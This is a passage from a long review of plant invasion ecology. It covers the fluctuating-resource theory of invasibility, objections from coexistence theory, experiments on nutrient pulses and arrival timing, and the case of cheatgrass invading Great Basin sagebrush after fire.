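An opening makes no difference if no seeds reach it. If a meadow opened in one year out of five, and a species' seeds arrived in one year out of four, independently of the openings, both would happen in the same year about once in 20 years on average. An ecologist could watch for a decade and see open ground without invaders in some years and seeds that failed to establish in others. Davis and colleagues therefore limited the theory to invasibility, only one of the three influences on an invasion, and doubted that any single theory could explain even invasibility in every environment.

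Davis and colleagues were unsure how far the theory applied to animals, noting that aggression and dominance may make an invading animal less dependent on unused resources. A plant usually has to live on what its neighbours leave, but an animal can sometimes drive a resident away from its food. For example, one ant colony might expel another from a tree where the residents were eating all the food. Availability was zero, but the newcomers could still get in by taking over the residents' uptake.

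Others have nevertheless applied the theory well outside plant ecology. *Cancer: an emergent property of disturbed resource-rich environments?* applies it to tumours, on the same assumption that an invader proliferates when it finds resources and little competition. Each extension needs evidence that the newcomers depend on resources the residents leave unused. If newcomers can seize resources already in use, a shortage of unused resources protects the residents much less.

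### The objection from coexistence theory

Three years before the theory appeared, *The roles of harsh and fluctuating conditions in the dynamics of ecological communities* (Chesson and Huntly, 1997) criticised a closely related idea. Many ecologists believed that harsh or changeable conditions weaken competition and so allow similar species to live together. Chesson and Huntly objected that this overlooks the harm that harsh conditions do to the species they are supposed to help. For example, frost may thin out a newcomer's competitors, but it also kills the newcomer's seedlings.

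A simple model with invented numbers shows how competition can cancel growth. Without competition, a resident species would grow at a rate of 1.0 a year and a newcomer at 0.8. Competition subtracts the same amount from both rates. The resident increases until competition subtracts 1.0 and its growth stops. The newcomer's rate is then 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, so it dies out.

Regular mowing would subtract another 0.4 from both species' growth rates. The resident would then stop growing sooner, when competition subtracts only 0.6. Competition is 40% weaker than before, but the newcomer's rate is still 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, because mowing lowers it by as much as the weaker competition raises it.

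A single disturbance has a different effect for a while. Suppose there is no mowing, and a burrowing animal kills half the resident plants in a patch, so competition subtracts 0.5 from each species' growth rate. A new species whose seed arrives afterwards escapes the damage and can grow at 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 a year, while the resident grows at 0.5. Both increase at first, but as the resident recovers, the newcomer's rate falls back to −0.2, and the newcomer slowly disappears from the patch.

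For the newcomer to stay, something else has to favour it. Chesson and Huntly argue that fluctuations promote coexistence only if they create niche opportunities in space or time. A newcomer might, for instance, grow well in cool, wet springs when the resident is barely active. Chesson and Huntly add that the important effects depend on departures from the simple adding and subtracting that most ecological models assume. The example above also uses this simple arithmetic.

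Shea and Chesson extended the term "niche opportunity" to invasions, where it covers resources, natural enemies, the physical environment and how all of these vary. They thought that disrupting a community might greatly increase such opportunities, especially if its original members were less well adapted to the new conditions. Davis, Grime and Thompson instead emphasized that a disturbance helps newcomers by reducing the resources that residents take up. In their theory, this advantage ends when the residents recover. But if the disturbance also leaves conditions that suit the residents poorly, they may never fully recover.

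### A test over good years and bad

Coexistence theorists usually judge a species by its invasion growth rate, its average growth while it is rare and the other species are established. As *Permanence via invasion graphs* (2022) explains, ecologists often equate coexistence with positive values of this rate, because a species that grows when rare can recover from a bad spell. In a simple form the rate is

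$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln \lambda_t$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the factor by which the population multiplies in year $t$ and $n$ is the number of years. A newcomer that doubles in one year and loses 60% of its plants in the next has factors of 2 and 0.4. Over the two years it shrinks to 0.8 of its original size, and $r$ is about −0.11. An observer who saw only the good year would call the invasion a success.

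Schoolmaster and Snyder (2007), in *Invasibility in a spatiotemporally fluctuating environment is determined by the periodicity*, used this kind of average to test whether a fluctuating environment is easier to invade. Their model has two perennial plants, a resident and a newcomer. Adults compete with the seedlings around them, and a seed's chance of establishing rises and falls in regular waves across space and time. Conditions are good for both species in the same places at the same times. The newcomer's long-run growth rate would be zero if conditions never changed, so any other value is due to the fluctuations.

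The outcome depended on turnover, the share of a population that new plants replace each year. When the resident had a turnover of 90% and the newcomer 50%, rapid fluctuations helped the newcomer and slow ones slightly hindered it. When the resident's turnover was 10%, rapid fluctuations hindered the newcomer and slow ones helped it.

This happens because of where the residents accumulate. A resident with high turnover soon becomes dense wherever seeds have recently established well. If conditions change quickly, those places turn poor while the residents are still crowded into them, which leaves the newly good places relatively empty. If conditions change slowly, the residents have time to fill the good places, and a newcomer meets the heaviest competition where it could otherwise do best. A resident with low turnover hardly responds to rapid changes, and it responds so slowly to slow ones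 that a faster newcomer can reach the good places first.

Schoolmaster and Snyder concluded that short fluctuations should help invaders most in grassland and similar vegetation with rapid turnover, and that the successful invaders there should be relatively long-lived. In forests, longer fluctuations should matter more and favour invaders with faster turnover. Their model tests the theory only indirectly, because it varies the chance of establishment without tracking any resource. It is also limited to small fluctuations around an average, but they found similar patterns with more realistic variation and in a model of annual plants with buried seed.

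They also questioned the prediction that productivity has no general relationship with invasibility. Trees in the American tropics turn over faster on more fertile soil and where more rain falls. If productive vegetation generally turns over faster, productivity would raise or lower invasibility depending on the speed of the fluctuations. That result would still fit the prediction, but for a different reason than the 2000 paper gives.

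### Whether the theory concerns only entry

One reply to the objection is that the theory is about how an invader gets in, while coexistence is about what happens later. The measures of invasibility that Davis and colleagues proposed support this reading, because they concern a seed's chance of establishing or the growth of invaders over a fixed period, and neither requires the newcomer to stay permanently. In the example of the damaged patch, the newcomer enters when resources are free and stops increasing as the resident recovers, much as the theory implies. The argument about costs and benefits does not refute the predictions about the period just after a pulse or disturbance.

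The reply does not apply to every claim in the paper. Davis and colleagues also suggested that the conditions that let a species enter may help it persist, because fluctuations in the intensity of competition could prevent one species from excluding another. They put this cautiously, but it is a claim about coexistence, which weaker competition alone does not establish. They remained interested in what happens after entry, and the title of a 2005 paper by Davis, Thompson and Grime describes invasibility as "the local mechanism driving community assembly and species diversity".

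The prediction that fluctuating environments are easier to invade is also open to challenge, because it compares whole environments over long periods. A fluctuating environment may have many brief openings and still be harder to invade overall if the residents usually reach the good places first. Schoolmaster and Snyder found such cases in their model. The prediction therefore needs the further condition that the residents respond too slowly to use most of the extra resources themselves.

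Repeated disturbances also complicate the theory, because species can help one another as well as compete. *Coexistence and Extinction in Flow-Kick Systems* (2025) analyses models in which sudden disturbances interrupt the ordinary growth of populations. When species help one another, directly or indirectly, a disturbance that mainly affects one species can drive another extinct, even if it has little direct effect on the second. A newcomer that relies on a resident for shade or nitrogen could therefore be harmed by the same disturbance that frees resources for it.

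*Increases in multiple resources promote competitive ability of naturalized non-native plants* reports that natives still had more biomass than non-natives in 38% of the species pairs when light and nutrients were plentiful. Like many experiments on competition between native and non-native plants, this one measured only the early stage. Biomass after a short experiment gives some indication of later success but, as the paper acknowledges, cannot show how often the non-natives would eventually exclude the natives.

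In the invented example, the newcomer declines at 0.2 a year once the resident has recovered. At that rate, a population of 1,000 plants would take about 35 years to fall to a single plant, so a field study of three or four years could easily record the declining newcomer as an established invader.

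## 2001 to 2026: how long an opening lasts and who arrives in time

The simplest way to test the theory is to fertilise some plots, leave others alone and compare how newcomers do. If they do better on the fertilised plots, they benefit from a larger supply, but this doesn't show that they benefit from a fluctuating one, since the same nutrients spread evenly over the season might have helped them just as much. To test fluctuation, an experimenter has to give every plot the same total and vary only the timing.

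Timing can make a large difference. In an invented example, a plot receives 120 units of nitrogen over 12 weeks. The resident plants can absorb at most 12 units a week, and any they don't absorb stay in the soil.

| Delivery | Largest amount left over at the end of a week | Weeks that end with nitrogen left over |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units every week | 0 | 0 |
| 20 units every second week | 8 | 6 |
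| 120 units in the first week | 108 | 9 |

Under the theory, the steadily supplied plot stays closed and the other two open for a while. The length of the invasion window after a single pulse is roughly

$$T = \frac{P}{c - g}$$

where $P$ is the size of the pulse, $c$ is the most the residents can take up in a week, and $g$ is the regular weekly supply, which occupies part of that capacity. In the last row of the table there is no regular supply, so the window lasts 120/12 = 10 weeks.

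Residents rarely keep the same capacity for that long. If the extra nitrogen made them grow enough to raise their capacity by half every week, they would clear the pulse in the fifth week. If a disturbance instead killed so many plants that $c$ fell below $g$, unused nitrogen would keep accumulating until the survivors had regrown.

Whether invaders appear to benefit from added resources also depends on whether their biomass is measured alone or as a share of the total. *Artificial light at night alters the relative dominance of invasive plants* is mainly about lighting, but the experiment also included nutrient enrichment. Enrichment raised the above-ground biomass of the invasive species by about 273% and that of the native communities by about 98%, but the estimated change in the invaders' share was too uncertain to show a clear shift in their favour.

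### Pulses timed against arrivals

In an early field test published in 2001, Davis and M. Pelsor manipulated water and competition in an old field and found that fluctuations lasting only weeks affected invasion. *Timing is everything* cites the experiment as one of several that controlled the number of arrivals and still found more invasion after disturbance. It also cites Davis and Pelsor for the point that early establishment often predicts which species will be present later.

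Outdoors, an experimenter has little control over how large a resource pulse is, how long it lasts or whether seeds arrive at the same time. Stevens and Li (2011), in *Fluctuating resource availability increases invasibility in microbial microcosms*, instead used small laboratory containers of aquatic organisms. They controlled the total quantity of resources, the number of invaders, how often the pulses recurred and when the pulses came relative to the invaders' arrival.

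Invasion success rose with resource pulses, and invaders did well when a pulse coincided with their arrival. This supports the theory more directly than a fertiliser experiment does, because the total supply did not differ. But some invaders gained no more from large pulses than from a continuous supply, so the benefit of a pulse depends partly on the species, even when it arrives at the right moment.

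The same two ecologists later used a design of this kind in *Community temporal variability increases with fluctuating resource availability* (Li and Stevens, 2017). They set up resident communities of five green algae and five protozoans. Some containers received 1.155 ml of concentrated nutrient medium on each of two consecutive days, and others received 0.055 ml on each of 42 days, for the same total of 2.31 ml. A control group received none, so the experiment could separate the effect of extra nutrients from the effect of delivering them quickly.

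Two weeks after assembling the residents, Li and Stevens introduced two more algae and two more protozoans. The large pulse came before the newcomers in one treatment, with them in another and after them in a third. Li and Stevens reasoned that newcomers arriving with a pulse could take a large part of it, whereas those that came too early or too late would leave it to the residents. Each of the five treatments had eight containers.

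This second paper was about what happened to the residents. Li and Stevens measured how much the community's total density varied over time by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. All the enriched communities varied more than the controls, and those that received the large pulse varied more than those fed a little every day. The timing of the pulse relative to the newcomers' arrival made no significant difference.

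The large swings accompanied a loss of compensation among species. In the steadier communities, one species tended to increase as another declined, which kept the total fairly even, while in the more variable ones, species rose and fell together. If the residents' uptake also fell when they declined together, one pulse could lead to a second opening some time after the first had closed. Li and Stevens did not measure uptake, so this is only a possibility. They also caution that laboratory pulses may differ greatly from natural ones and that their choice of invaders was arbitrary.

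### How quickly residents close an opening

Celia Symons and Shelley Arnott tested how long an opening lasts by creating one and introducing newcomers at different times. They worked with zooplankton, small animals that drift in the water, in a shallow subarctic pond near Churchill, on Hudson Bay. Large flocks of snow geese raise nutrient levels and salinity in the area's ponds. For *Timing is everything*, Symons and Arnott imitated these changes in 48 plastic enclosures of 157 litres each.

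Some enclosures received nutrients, some salt, some both and some neither. Nutrients increase the food supply by feeding the algae that zooplankton eat. Salt kills some of the resident zooplankton and slows the metabolism of others, so the residents eat less. Symons and Arnott then added a mixture of zooplankton from about 50 nearby pools and ponds after 5, 14 or 23 days. They expected salt to keep the community open for longer, because it left fewer residents to take up the resources.

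Their results for the two treatments, compared with untouched enclosures, were:

| Newcomers arrived after | Added nutrients | Added salt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | Easier to invade | Easier to invade |
| 14 days | No difference | Easier to invade |
| 23 days | No difference | No difference |

The opening that nutrients created therefore closed between the fifth and fourteenth days, and the one that salt created closed between the fourteenth and twenty-third. Enclosures with both treatments were the easiest to invade at the start, as the theory predicts when resource supply rises and uptake falls together.

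Symons and Arnott added more nutrients every nine days, so the supply running out cannot explain why the opening closed. Chlorophyll, their measure of algal food, was still high in the enriched enclosures on the fourteenth day. By then the residents had multiplied, especially *Daphnia tenebrosa*, a large water flea that reproduces quickly. This is good evidence that residents can close an opening by raising their own uptake, even while supply stays above its old level.

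Salt left fewer residents to begin the recovery. Copepods, which dominated the salted enclosures, have a longer life cycle than water fleas and probably take longer to recapture resources. Salt stress also tends to reduce reproduction. In the formula for the length of a window, nutrients raised $P$ but also helped $c$ grow, whereas salt lowered $c$ and slowed its recovery.

The number of arrivals probably doesn't explain the pattern. Symons and Arnott introduced an average of 79 animals after the short delay, 58 after the medium one and 71 after the long one. The drop from 79 to 58 may have exaggerated the early decline in invasion, but the last group was nearly as large as the first and had little success anywhere. The pond was colder on the later dates, which could have contributed slightly.

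Some species arrived during the opening and still failed to establish. Across the three introductions, Symons and Arnott found 13 species that were absent from the resident community, and seven established in at least one enclosure. Six of the seven were cladocerans (water fleas and their relatives) that reproduce without mating, and the other was a copepod that needs a mate. The successful species were also the most numerous among the arrivals. A brief opening probably favours animals that can build a population from a few individuals before the residents recover.

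The length of an opening in a pond cannot be applied directly to a meadow, because a water flea population can multiply many times in a summer, while a perennial grass may need years to spread across a bare patch. It is more useful to compare the time residents need to recover with the time before newcomers arrive. Schoolmaster and Snyder had similarly concluded from their model that the effect of a fluctuation depends on how fast the resident population turns over.

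### Pulses that did not help

Small pulses may not produce an opening. In an experiment published in *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* in 2026, Zhang, Yu and Liu planted five invasive species into 18 assemblages of native wetland plants. They compared a constant low supply of nutrients, a constant high supply, a single large pulse and multiple small pulses. The constant high supply increased the invaders' share of the biomass compared with the constant low supply. The single large pulse had much the same effect, but the small pulses reduced the invaders' share.

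In its strongest version, the fluctuation prediction is that a large pulse helps invaders more than a constant high supply, but here it did not. The results for small pulses were worse for the theory if any fluctuation is supposed to help, but they fit its condition that supply must outpace uptake. Perhaps the native plants absorbed each small pulse before the invaders could use much of it. In the invented plot at the start of this section, ten pulses of 12 units would leave nothing unused at the end of any week, even though the supply would still fluctuate.

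In the wetland experiment, enrichment promoted invasion most when the invader was closely related to the natives, and small nutrient pulses also suppressed it most in that case. This may be because related plants need similar resources at similar times, so a shortage makes them compete and a surplus eases the competition. That would agree with Fargione and colleagues' prairie experiment, in which residents most strongly suppressed newcomers that used resources as they did.

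It is less clear whether native diversity alters the effect. Zhang, Yu and Liu found no significant effect of native species richness, and no sign that richness changed the response to nutrients, but their assemblages contained only one, two or four species. A larger experiment had found such an effect in *Chromolaena odorata*, a daisy-family plant from the Americas that forms dense stands across much of the tropics. Zheng, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Nutrient fluctuation has different effects on a tropical invader*, grew it in 315 artificial communities with resident plants either from its home range or from a region it has invaded.

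Nutrient fluctuation had a weaker effect on invasion in communities with more species, and its effect was strongest in species-poor communities from the invaded region. Zheng and colleagues suggest that competition for the fluctuating resources may help explain why diverse communities resist invaders. A diverse community could include some species that respond quickly to a sudden supply, leaving less for a newcomer, which would shorten or shrink the opening.

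The effect of the residents' origin is harder to explain with resources alone. Plants from the home range of *Chromolaena* share an evolutionary history with it and may compete with it in ways that plants elsewhere do not. Soil organisms may also play a part. In *Soil microbes mediate the effects of resource variability on plant invasion*, Zhang, van Kleunen and colleagues grew eight invasive species in competition with five native communities and concluded that microbes alter how resource variability affects invasion. Measuring resource supply and plant uptake may therefore not be enough to predict how a newcomer will respond.

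### Three weeks late

Wei, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how *Chromolaena* fares when the residents have had a head start, in *Growth and Competition of the Tropical Invader Chromolaena odorata Are Inhibited by Late Arrival*. They planted it with seven native species in a garden in Guilin, southern China, 21 days before the natives, on the same day or 21 days after them. Each one-square-metre plot held 36 seedlings, of which 81%, 42% or 22% were *Chromolaena*. Half the plots received added nitrogen, at roughly the rate that pollution is projected to reach in Asia by 2030. Each combination had five replicates, for a total of 90 plots.

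The invader grew much less when it was planted after the natives. The following figures give the reduction in its biomass compared with planting on the same day.

| *Chromolaena* among the seedlings | Loss without added nitrogen | Loss with added nitrogen |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 75% | 55% |
| 42% | 88% | 74% |
| 22% | 86% | 69% |

Nitrogen weakened the penalty for late planting at every density but did not remove it. In the plots where *Chromolaena* was scarcest, late planting without nitrogen reduced its biomass to 14, on a scale where simultaneous planting without nitrogen is 100. Nitrogen raised the late plants to about 70, which Wei and colleagues could not distinguish statistically from 100. But it also raised the simultaneously planted ones to 217, so although the late plants gained more in proportion, the absolute gap widened.

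The invader's share of total plant biomass is a better guide to competition, and nitrogen's effect on that share depended more clearly on when the invader arrived. Nitrogen increased the share by 173% to 228% when *Chromolaena* arrived late, but had no significant effect when it arrived early. When it arrived with the natives, the effect was significant only in the plots where *Chromolaena* was scarcest. Extra nitrogen seems to have helped the invader compete mainly where the natives already had the advantage.

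Statistical support for this conclusion is uneven. In the analysis of all treatments together, nitrogen significantly changed the effect of arrival order on the invader's share of biomass, but not on its height or total biomass. The large percentages for late arrivals also come partly from their very low starting point.

Wei and colleagues think the natives held *Chromolaena* back mainly by taking up resources before it could. Late arrivals without added nitrogen had less nitrogen in their leaves, and the invader's share was lower where the natives had more biomass. Both observations fit competition for nitrogen, but Wei and colleagues didn't measure soil nitrogen and could not rule out that the natives released chemicals harmful to the invader.

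The late plants also had three weeks less to grow before the October harvest. Wei and colleagues argue that this made little difference because growth had slowed markedly by then. They are more cautious about the timing of the fertiliser, which all the treated plots began to receive on 2 July. The late arrivals had been growing for 19 days by that date and the plants in the other treatments for 40, so nitrogen reached *Chromolaena* at different stages of its development.

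The experiment tests late arrival and extra supply, but it doesn't isolate fluctuation, because the plots without nitrogen received only water and so got less nitrogen in total. The natives' head start was also short compared with the age of an established meadow, and the invader arrived as a seedling, which avoids the risk of dying soon after germination. The disadvantage of arriving late could well be larger in old, closed vegetation. A pulse of nitrogen might also do less to offset that disadvantage there, since the residents would have full root systems to absorb the nitrogen.

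Not all other species show this pattern. Wei and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which invasive species generally benefited from arriving early, but also a 2025 study by Matos and Ward in which an invasive grass did not. A newcomer that does not depend on arriving first loses less by missing an opening.

A plant can also be late in the sense that it does most of its growing after its neighbours each year. The cordgrass *Spartina alterniflora* grows late in the season in the coastal wetlands it has invaded. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Reduced phenological differences under nitrogen enrichment facilitate invasion by a late-growing plant* that nitrogen made it more competitive and reduced the difference between its growing season and that of the natives. They argue that this difference in timing had helped to protect the native community. Extra nutrients can change when a species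 uses resources as well as how much is available to it.

### What happens after entry

If recapture closes the community to later arrivals, we might also expect it to remove the newcomers that got in. Experiments on biotic resistance, the harm that resident organisms do to an invader's performance, give some indication of how often this happens. *Dynamics of biotic resistance to plant invasions* (Sheppard, Brian and colleagues, 2026) combined 240 such experiments. For competition and diversity, it included only experiments in which the native plants were established before the newcomer arrived.

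They measured resistance with Hedges' $g$, which is, apart from a small correction,

$$g = \frac{\bar{x}_R - \bar{x}_0}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}_R$ is the newcomer's average performance with the resident organisms, $\bar{x}_0$ is its average without them, and $s$ is the standard deviation of performance within the groups. Studies of diversity compare the most diverse community with the least diverse one. A negative value means the residents, or their diversity, reduced the newcomer's performance.

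The average was −0.77, so residents generally held newcomers back. Competition had the strongest effect, followed by animals and diseases that attack plants above ground. Attacks below ground had no consistent effect, perhaps because many soil experiments do not separate harmful microbes from helpful ones. In the 62 studies that also tested native newcomers, Sheppard and colleagues found no significant difference between native and alien species. This fits the view of Davis and colleagues that both enter communities by the same processes, though the data are too limited to settle this.

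Competition reduced survival less than it reduced growth, reproduction or population growth rate. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that a shortage of resources can stunt a plant and keep it from setting much seed without killing it. They also note that even the most suppressive communities often fail to exclude the newcomer completely. A plant that enters during an opening may therefore remain, small and setting little seed, long after the resident plants have recaptured the resources.

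A newcomer's population can persist despite strong resistance from residents. In an invented example, competition reduces the newcomer's yearly growth factor from 2.0 to 1.2, but its population still grows by 20% a year. If competition reduces the factor to 0.8, the population shrinks. Both cases would count as strong resistance in the meta-analysis, because $g$ compares performance with and without residents and does not show whether the population can replace itself. Only eight of the 240 studies measured population growth.

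Most of the studies were also short, with a median length of 28 weeks, and longer ones found weaker resistance. Sheppard and colleagues doubt that evolution explains this, since even the longest experiment lasted only 27 years. Perhaps some newcomers become harder to suppress as they mature. A grazing animal could kill a seedling in one bite, but an adult plant may survive the same damage.

Over much longer periods the relationship may reverse. Sheppard and colleagues compared species that had been in a region for between 6 and 523 years. Resistance was weaker against species with longer residence, up to about 200 years, and stronger again beyond that. The evidence for this curve is borderline, since including it only just improved the statistical model significantly ($P = 0.048$). It also comes from comparing species with different residence times rather than following any one invader over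 time.

This matters because people did not introduce species at random. If earlier generations brought in less competitive plants than later ones, the oldest arrivals would perform worse today even if the native communities had not changed. The relationship may also differ between habitats. Sheppard and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one of which found that resistance rose steadily with residence time, while the other found no long-term increase.

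To show how resistance could change over time, they built a model in which native enemies attack the invaders:

$$\frac{dI_i}{dt} = r_i I_i\left(1 - \frac{I_i}{K}\right) - \sum_j a_j I_i N_j$$

$$\frac{dN_j}{dt} = c\sum_i a_j I_i N_j - mN_j$$

$I_i$ is the density of invader type $i$, and $N_j$ is the density of native type $j$. A type can be a species or a genetic variant within one. Invader types differ in their growth rate $r_i$, and native types differ in their attack rate $a_j$. $K$ limits the density of each invader type, $c$ is now the rate at which natives convert the invaders they consume into their own growth, and $m$ is the natives' death rate.

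Fast-growing invader types become more common first. The natives that attack them best then have more to eat and multiply, which gradually reduces the invaders. In the simulations, resistance rose as natives multiplied, fell as invaders approached their maximum density, and then rose again as the natives changed. The curve in the meta-analysis shows a similar fall and recovery, but not the initial rise.

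The model contains no resources, so it cannot show whether residents remove a newcomer by taking resources back. Sheppard and colleagues modelled enemies to keep the mathematics simple, since a model of competition would also have to track resources. They expect competition to produce similar results but have not yet tested this. The model does give a reason to think that resistance can return after an invader has become common, through a process much slower than the regrowth that closes an opening.

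Some field evidence supports this. Soft brome, the exotic grass that established on fertilised serpentine plots in California, has a native competitor, *Vulpia microstachys*. Germain, Srivastava and Angert reported in 2020 that populations of the native had evolved to compete better for the resources soft brome uses. Garlic mustard increased in North America and then declined. Other researchers attributed the decline to harmful changes that build up in the soil where it grows. In New Zealand, similar soil effects appeared 100 to 300 years after plants invaded.

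Recapture, by contrast, took no more than 23 days in the subarctic pond. A newcomer that gets in before recapture may have decades or centuries before the community adapts to it, if it can maintain its numbers in competition with the recovered residents. It may also prevent the residents from recovering, as cheatgrass does in the western United States by fuelling fires that kill sagebrush.

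## Fire in sagebrush and the cycle between grass and fire, 1992 to 2026

The Great Basin, a dry region of mountains and valleys centred on Nevada and western Utah, is the most fully studied case of fire opening a community to an invader. Big sagebrush (*Artemisia tridentata*) grows there as scattered shrubs, with perennial grasses and forbs between them. Most rain and snow falls between November and May, and summers are hot and dry. Cheatgrass (*Bromus tectorum*), an exotic annual, germinates in autumn or spring, sets seed by early summer and dies, leaving dry straw. *Invasive Plant Species and the Great Basin* (Chambers, 2008) cites estimates that nearly pure stands of cheatgrass covered at least 2 million hectares in the 1990s, about 5% of the region, and that another 15 million hectares were at high risk.

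A fire can increase the supply of resources and reduce their uptake. Ash and heated soil release nutrients, and dead or damaged plants take up less water. Fire kills sagebrush, but many perennial grasses and forbs survive below ground and grow back. A survey of burned land cannot easily show how much those survivors matter, because places that have lost them usually differ in other ways too.

### Burning with and without the perennial herbs

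Chambers, Roundy and colleagues (2007), in *What makes Great Basin sagebrush ecosystems invasible by Bromus tectorum?*, used a factorial experiment to separate the effects of fire from those of losing perennial grasses and forbs. They chose sagebrush sites at low, middle and high elevations, from 1,710 to 2,380 metres, in both the Shoshone Mountains of Nevada and the Tintic Range of Utah. They killed the perennial grasses and forbs on some plots but not others, and burned some plots of each kind.

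Chambers, McArthur and colleagues described the methods of the same experiment earlier, in *Sagebrush Steppe and Pinyon-Juniper Ecosystems* (2005). Each plot was a circle 3.4 metres across around a single sagebrush. In late May the team sprayed herbicide on all, half or none of the herbs, covering every other plant with a small pot to spare half. In October they placed a metal barrel around each plot to be burned, added 4.5 kg of straw so that every fire had similar fuel, and lit it. They then sowed cheatgrass in grids of 100 seeds, which kept propagule pressure equal across the treatments, as the uniform sowing at Buxton had done. They harvested the plants in the summers of 2002 and 2003.

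Researchers measured soil water by counting the days between 1 April and 30 June when the soil was moist enough for plants to use. At a depth of 13 to 15 cm, plots with living herbs averaged 53.5 such days and plots without them 60.7. Burned plots averaged 60.3 days, compared with 53.8 on unburned ones. Removing the herbs and burning each added about a week of available water to the 91-day season. The gain appeared only in the first growing season, probably because plants on the burned plots had begun to grow back by the second. When sites were considered individually, removing the herbs made a significant difference only at the middle site in Utah, where it added about 20 days.

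Killing all the herbs also increased the nitrate available in the soil, again only in the first growing season. The averages for burning combine plots with living herbs and plots without them. Chambers and colleagues reported in 2007 that burning had only minor effects on water and nitrate where the herbs were not removed. So most of the water and nitrate that became available after a fire seems to have depended on the herbs being dead.

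On sites where enough seedlings emerged, cheatgrass biomass and seed production rose two- to threefold after removal, two- to sixfold after burning, and 10- to 30-fold after both. Neither treatment greatly changed how many plants survived to harvest. This resembles the pattern in Sheppard and colleagues' meta-analysis, where competition reduced growth and reproduction more than survival. Cheatgrass could also get into the intact plots, but it produced far less seed there.

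Available resources did not always lead to invasion. The highest sites had the most days of available water and some of the highest nitrate levels, but cheatgrass did poorly there, probably because of the cold. In Lonsdale's terms, cheatgrass was poorly matched to the climate, and freeing more nitrogen would not change that. Soil water varied more from year to year at low elevations, which Chambers and colleagues think may increase the potential for invasion. That agrees with the prediction that fluctuating environments are easier to invade, though two years at a handful of sites are a weak test. At the low site in Utah, almost no cheatgrass emerged in 2003.

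### Whether the effects add or multiply

The reported increases make it possible to check whether removal and fire simply added to each other. Suppose cheatgrass on an untreated plot produces 1 unit of seed. If removal multiplies this by $R$ and fire multiplies it by $F$, the gains from each alone are $R - 1$ and $F - 1$. If the gains add, a plot with both treatments should produce

$$1 + (R - 1) + (F - 1) = R + F - 1$$

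If each treatment instead multiplies whatever the other has left, the plot should produce $R \times F$. With $R$ between 2 and 3 and $F$ between 2 and 6, the results are:

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| If the gains add | 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 | 3 + 6 − 1 = 8 |
| If the effects multiply | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 6 = 18 |
| Reported increase | 10 | 30 |

Adding the separate effects of removal and fire cannot explain even the smallest reported increase, which was 10-fold. Multiplying them could explain increases of 10-fold to 18-fold, but not 30-fold unless removal or fire alone had an unusually large effect at that site. In some places the combination probably did more than multiply the separate effects. The ranges pool different sites and years, and biomass with seed number, so we can't tell from them how often this happened.

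The 2005 account by Chambers and colleagues calls the effects "additive" in the same passage that gives these figures, but on the ordinary scale of grams and seeds they are clearly more than additive. The word would be correct for an analysis of logarithms, because effects that multiply on the original scale add on the logarithmic one ($\ln(R \times F) = \ln R + \ln F$). The account doesn't give the scale of the analysis.

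Recapture could produce such a result. In an invented example, a plot receives 10 units of a resource and its plants take up 9, leaving 1. Killing the herbs reduces uptake to 7, which leaves 3. Fire releases 8 more units, but living herbs absorb 7 of them, which leaves 2. If the herbs are already dead when the plot burns, and the remaining plants absorb none of the extra supply, 18 − 7 = 11 units are left. Killing the herbs alone triples availability and fire alone doubles it, but together they raise it elevenfold, more than the sixfold increase expected from multiplying the two effects.

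The field measurements support only part of this explanation. An extra week or two of moist soil is small compared with a 30-fold increase in seed, although a count of days doesn't measure how much water the soil held each day. It's also unclear why cheatgrass grew two to six times as much after fire alone, since burning without removal barely changed water or nitrate. Burning raised potassium and phosphate in both states and slightly lengthened the time when the surface soil was both warm and wet. Either change may have helped the cheatgrass, as may the loss of the sagebrush.

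### How the survivors take the resources back

Perennial herbs have an advantage in recapturing water and nutrients after fire because of where their roots are and when they grow. Winter rain and snow soak into the deeper soil while most plants are dormant, and deep-rooted sagebrush uses this water during the dry summer. Removing sagebrush leaves more water deep in the soil, but in the top 30 cm, herbs take up much of the water that a fire or the loss of shrubs would otherwise leave unused (Prevey 2010). Cheatgrass also depends on water and nutrients that perennial grasses use (Roundy 2014). Where the herb layer is intact, native perennials usually increase after fire, so the resident plants can soon take up more than they did before.

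The age of the perennials matters too. Bottlebrush squirreltail (*Elymus elymoides*), a native bunchgrass, usually competes poorly with cheatgrass as a seedling but strongly once mature. A plant that regrows from a surviving base after a fire skips the seedling stage, but one that starts from seed must get through it among cheatgrass seedlings. Sowing a native grass therefore does not immediately replace the mature plants a site has lost.

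Condon, Weisberg and Chambers (2011), in *Abiotic and biotic influences on Bromus tectoreum invasion and Artemisia tridentata recovery*, looked for the same relationship across a landscape six years after a large wildfire. Cheatgrass covered less ground where perennial herbs covered more, and more ground on sunnier slopes. The study was observational, so some of the relationship could come from cheatgrass suppressing the herbs. Competition from the herbs is still likely to be part of the explanation, because in the removal experiment the researchers chose which plots lost their herbs.

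Trees can crowd out the perennials before a fire. Pinyon pine and juniper have spread into much of the sagebrush, and as they grow denser, the shrubs and herbs beneath them decline. Urza, Weisberg and colleagues (2017), in *Post-fire vegetation response at the woodland–shrubland interface*, studied prescribed fires in a canyon in the Shoshone Mountains, comparing plots where tree cover before the fires had been low, moderate or high (averaging 12%, 38% and 74%). Four years after burning, the low-cover and moderate-cover plots had similar vegetation, while the high-cover plots had only sparse annual forbs.

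The sparse plots were an exception, because they had lost most of their perennials but cheatgrass had not become dominant. An opening can therefore remain partly unfilled for several years, and it was not yet clear which plants would fill these plots. Cheatgrass increased most at the lowest of the canyon's three elevations, whereas the plots under dense trees were all at the middle one. The experiment had only one burned slope at each elevation, so other differences between the slopes may have affected the comparison.

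It is still uncertain what cover and density of surviving perennials a site needs to recover, which Roundy calls the critical question in deciding where to cut or burn trees. It would also be useful to know the soil nutrient level above which a community becomes invasible, but Chambers and colleagues knew of no study that had defined one.

### The grass that brings back the fire

The fires discussed so far have come from outside, as disturbances do in most work on fluctuating resources. In 1992 Carla D'Antonio and Peter Vitousek described a cycle between grass and fire in a review of invasions by exotic grasses. Urza and colleagues cite this cycle as an example of an invader changing the disturbance regime in its own favour. The growth of such an invader makes the next opening more likely.

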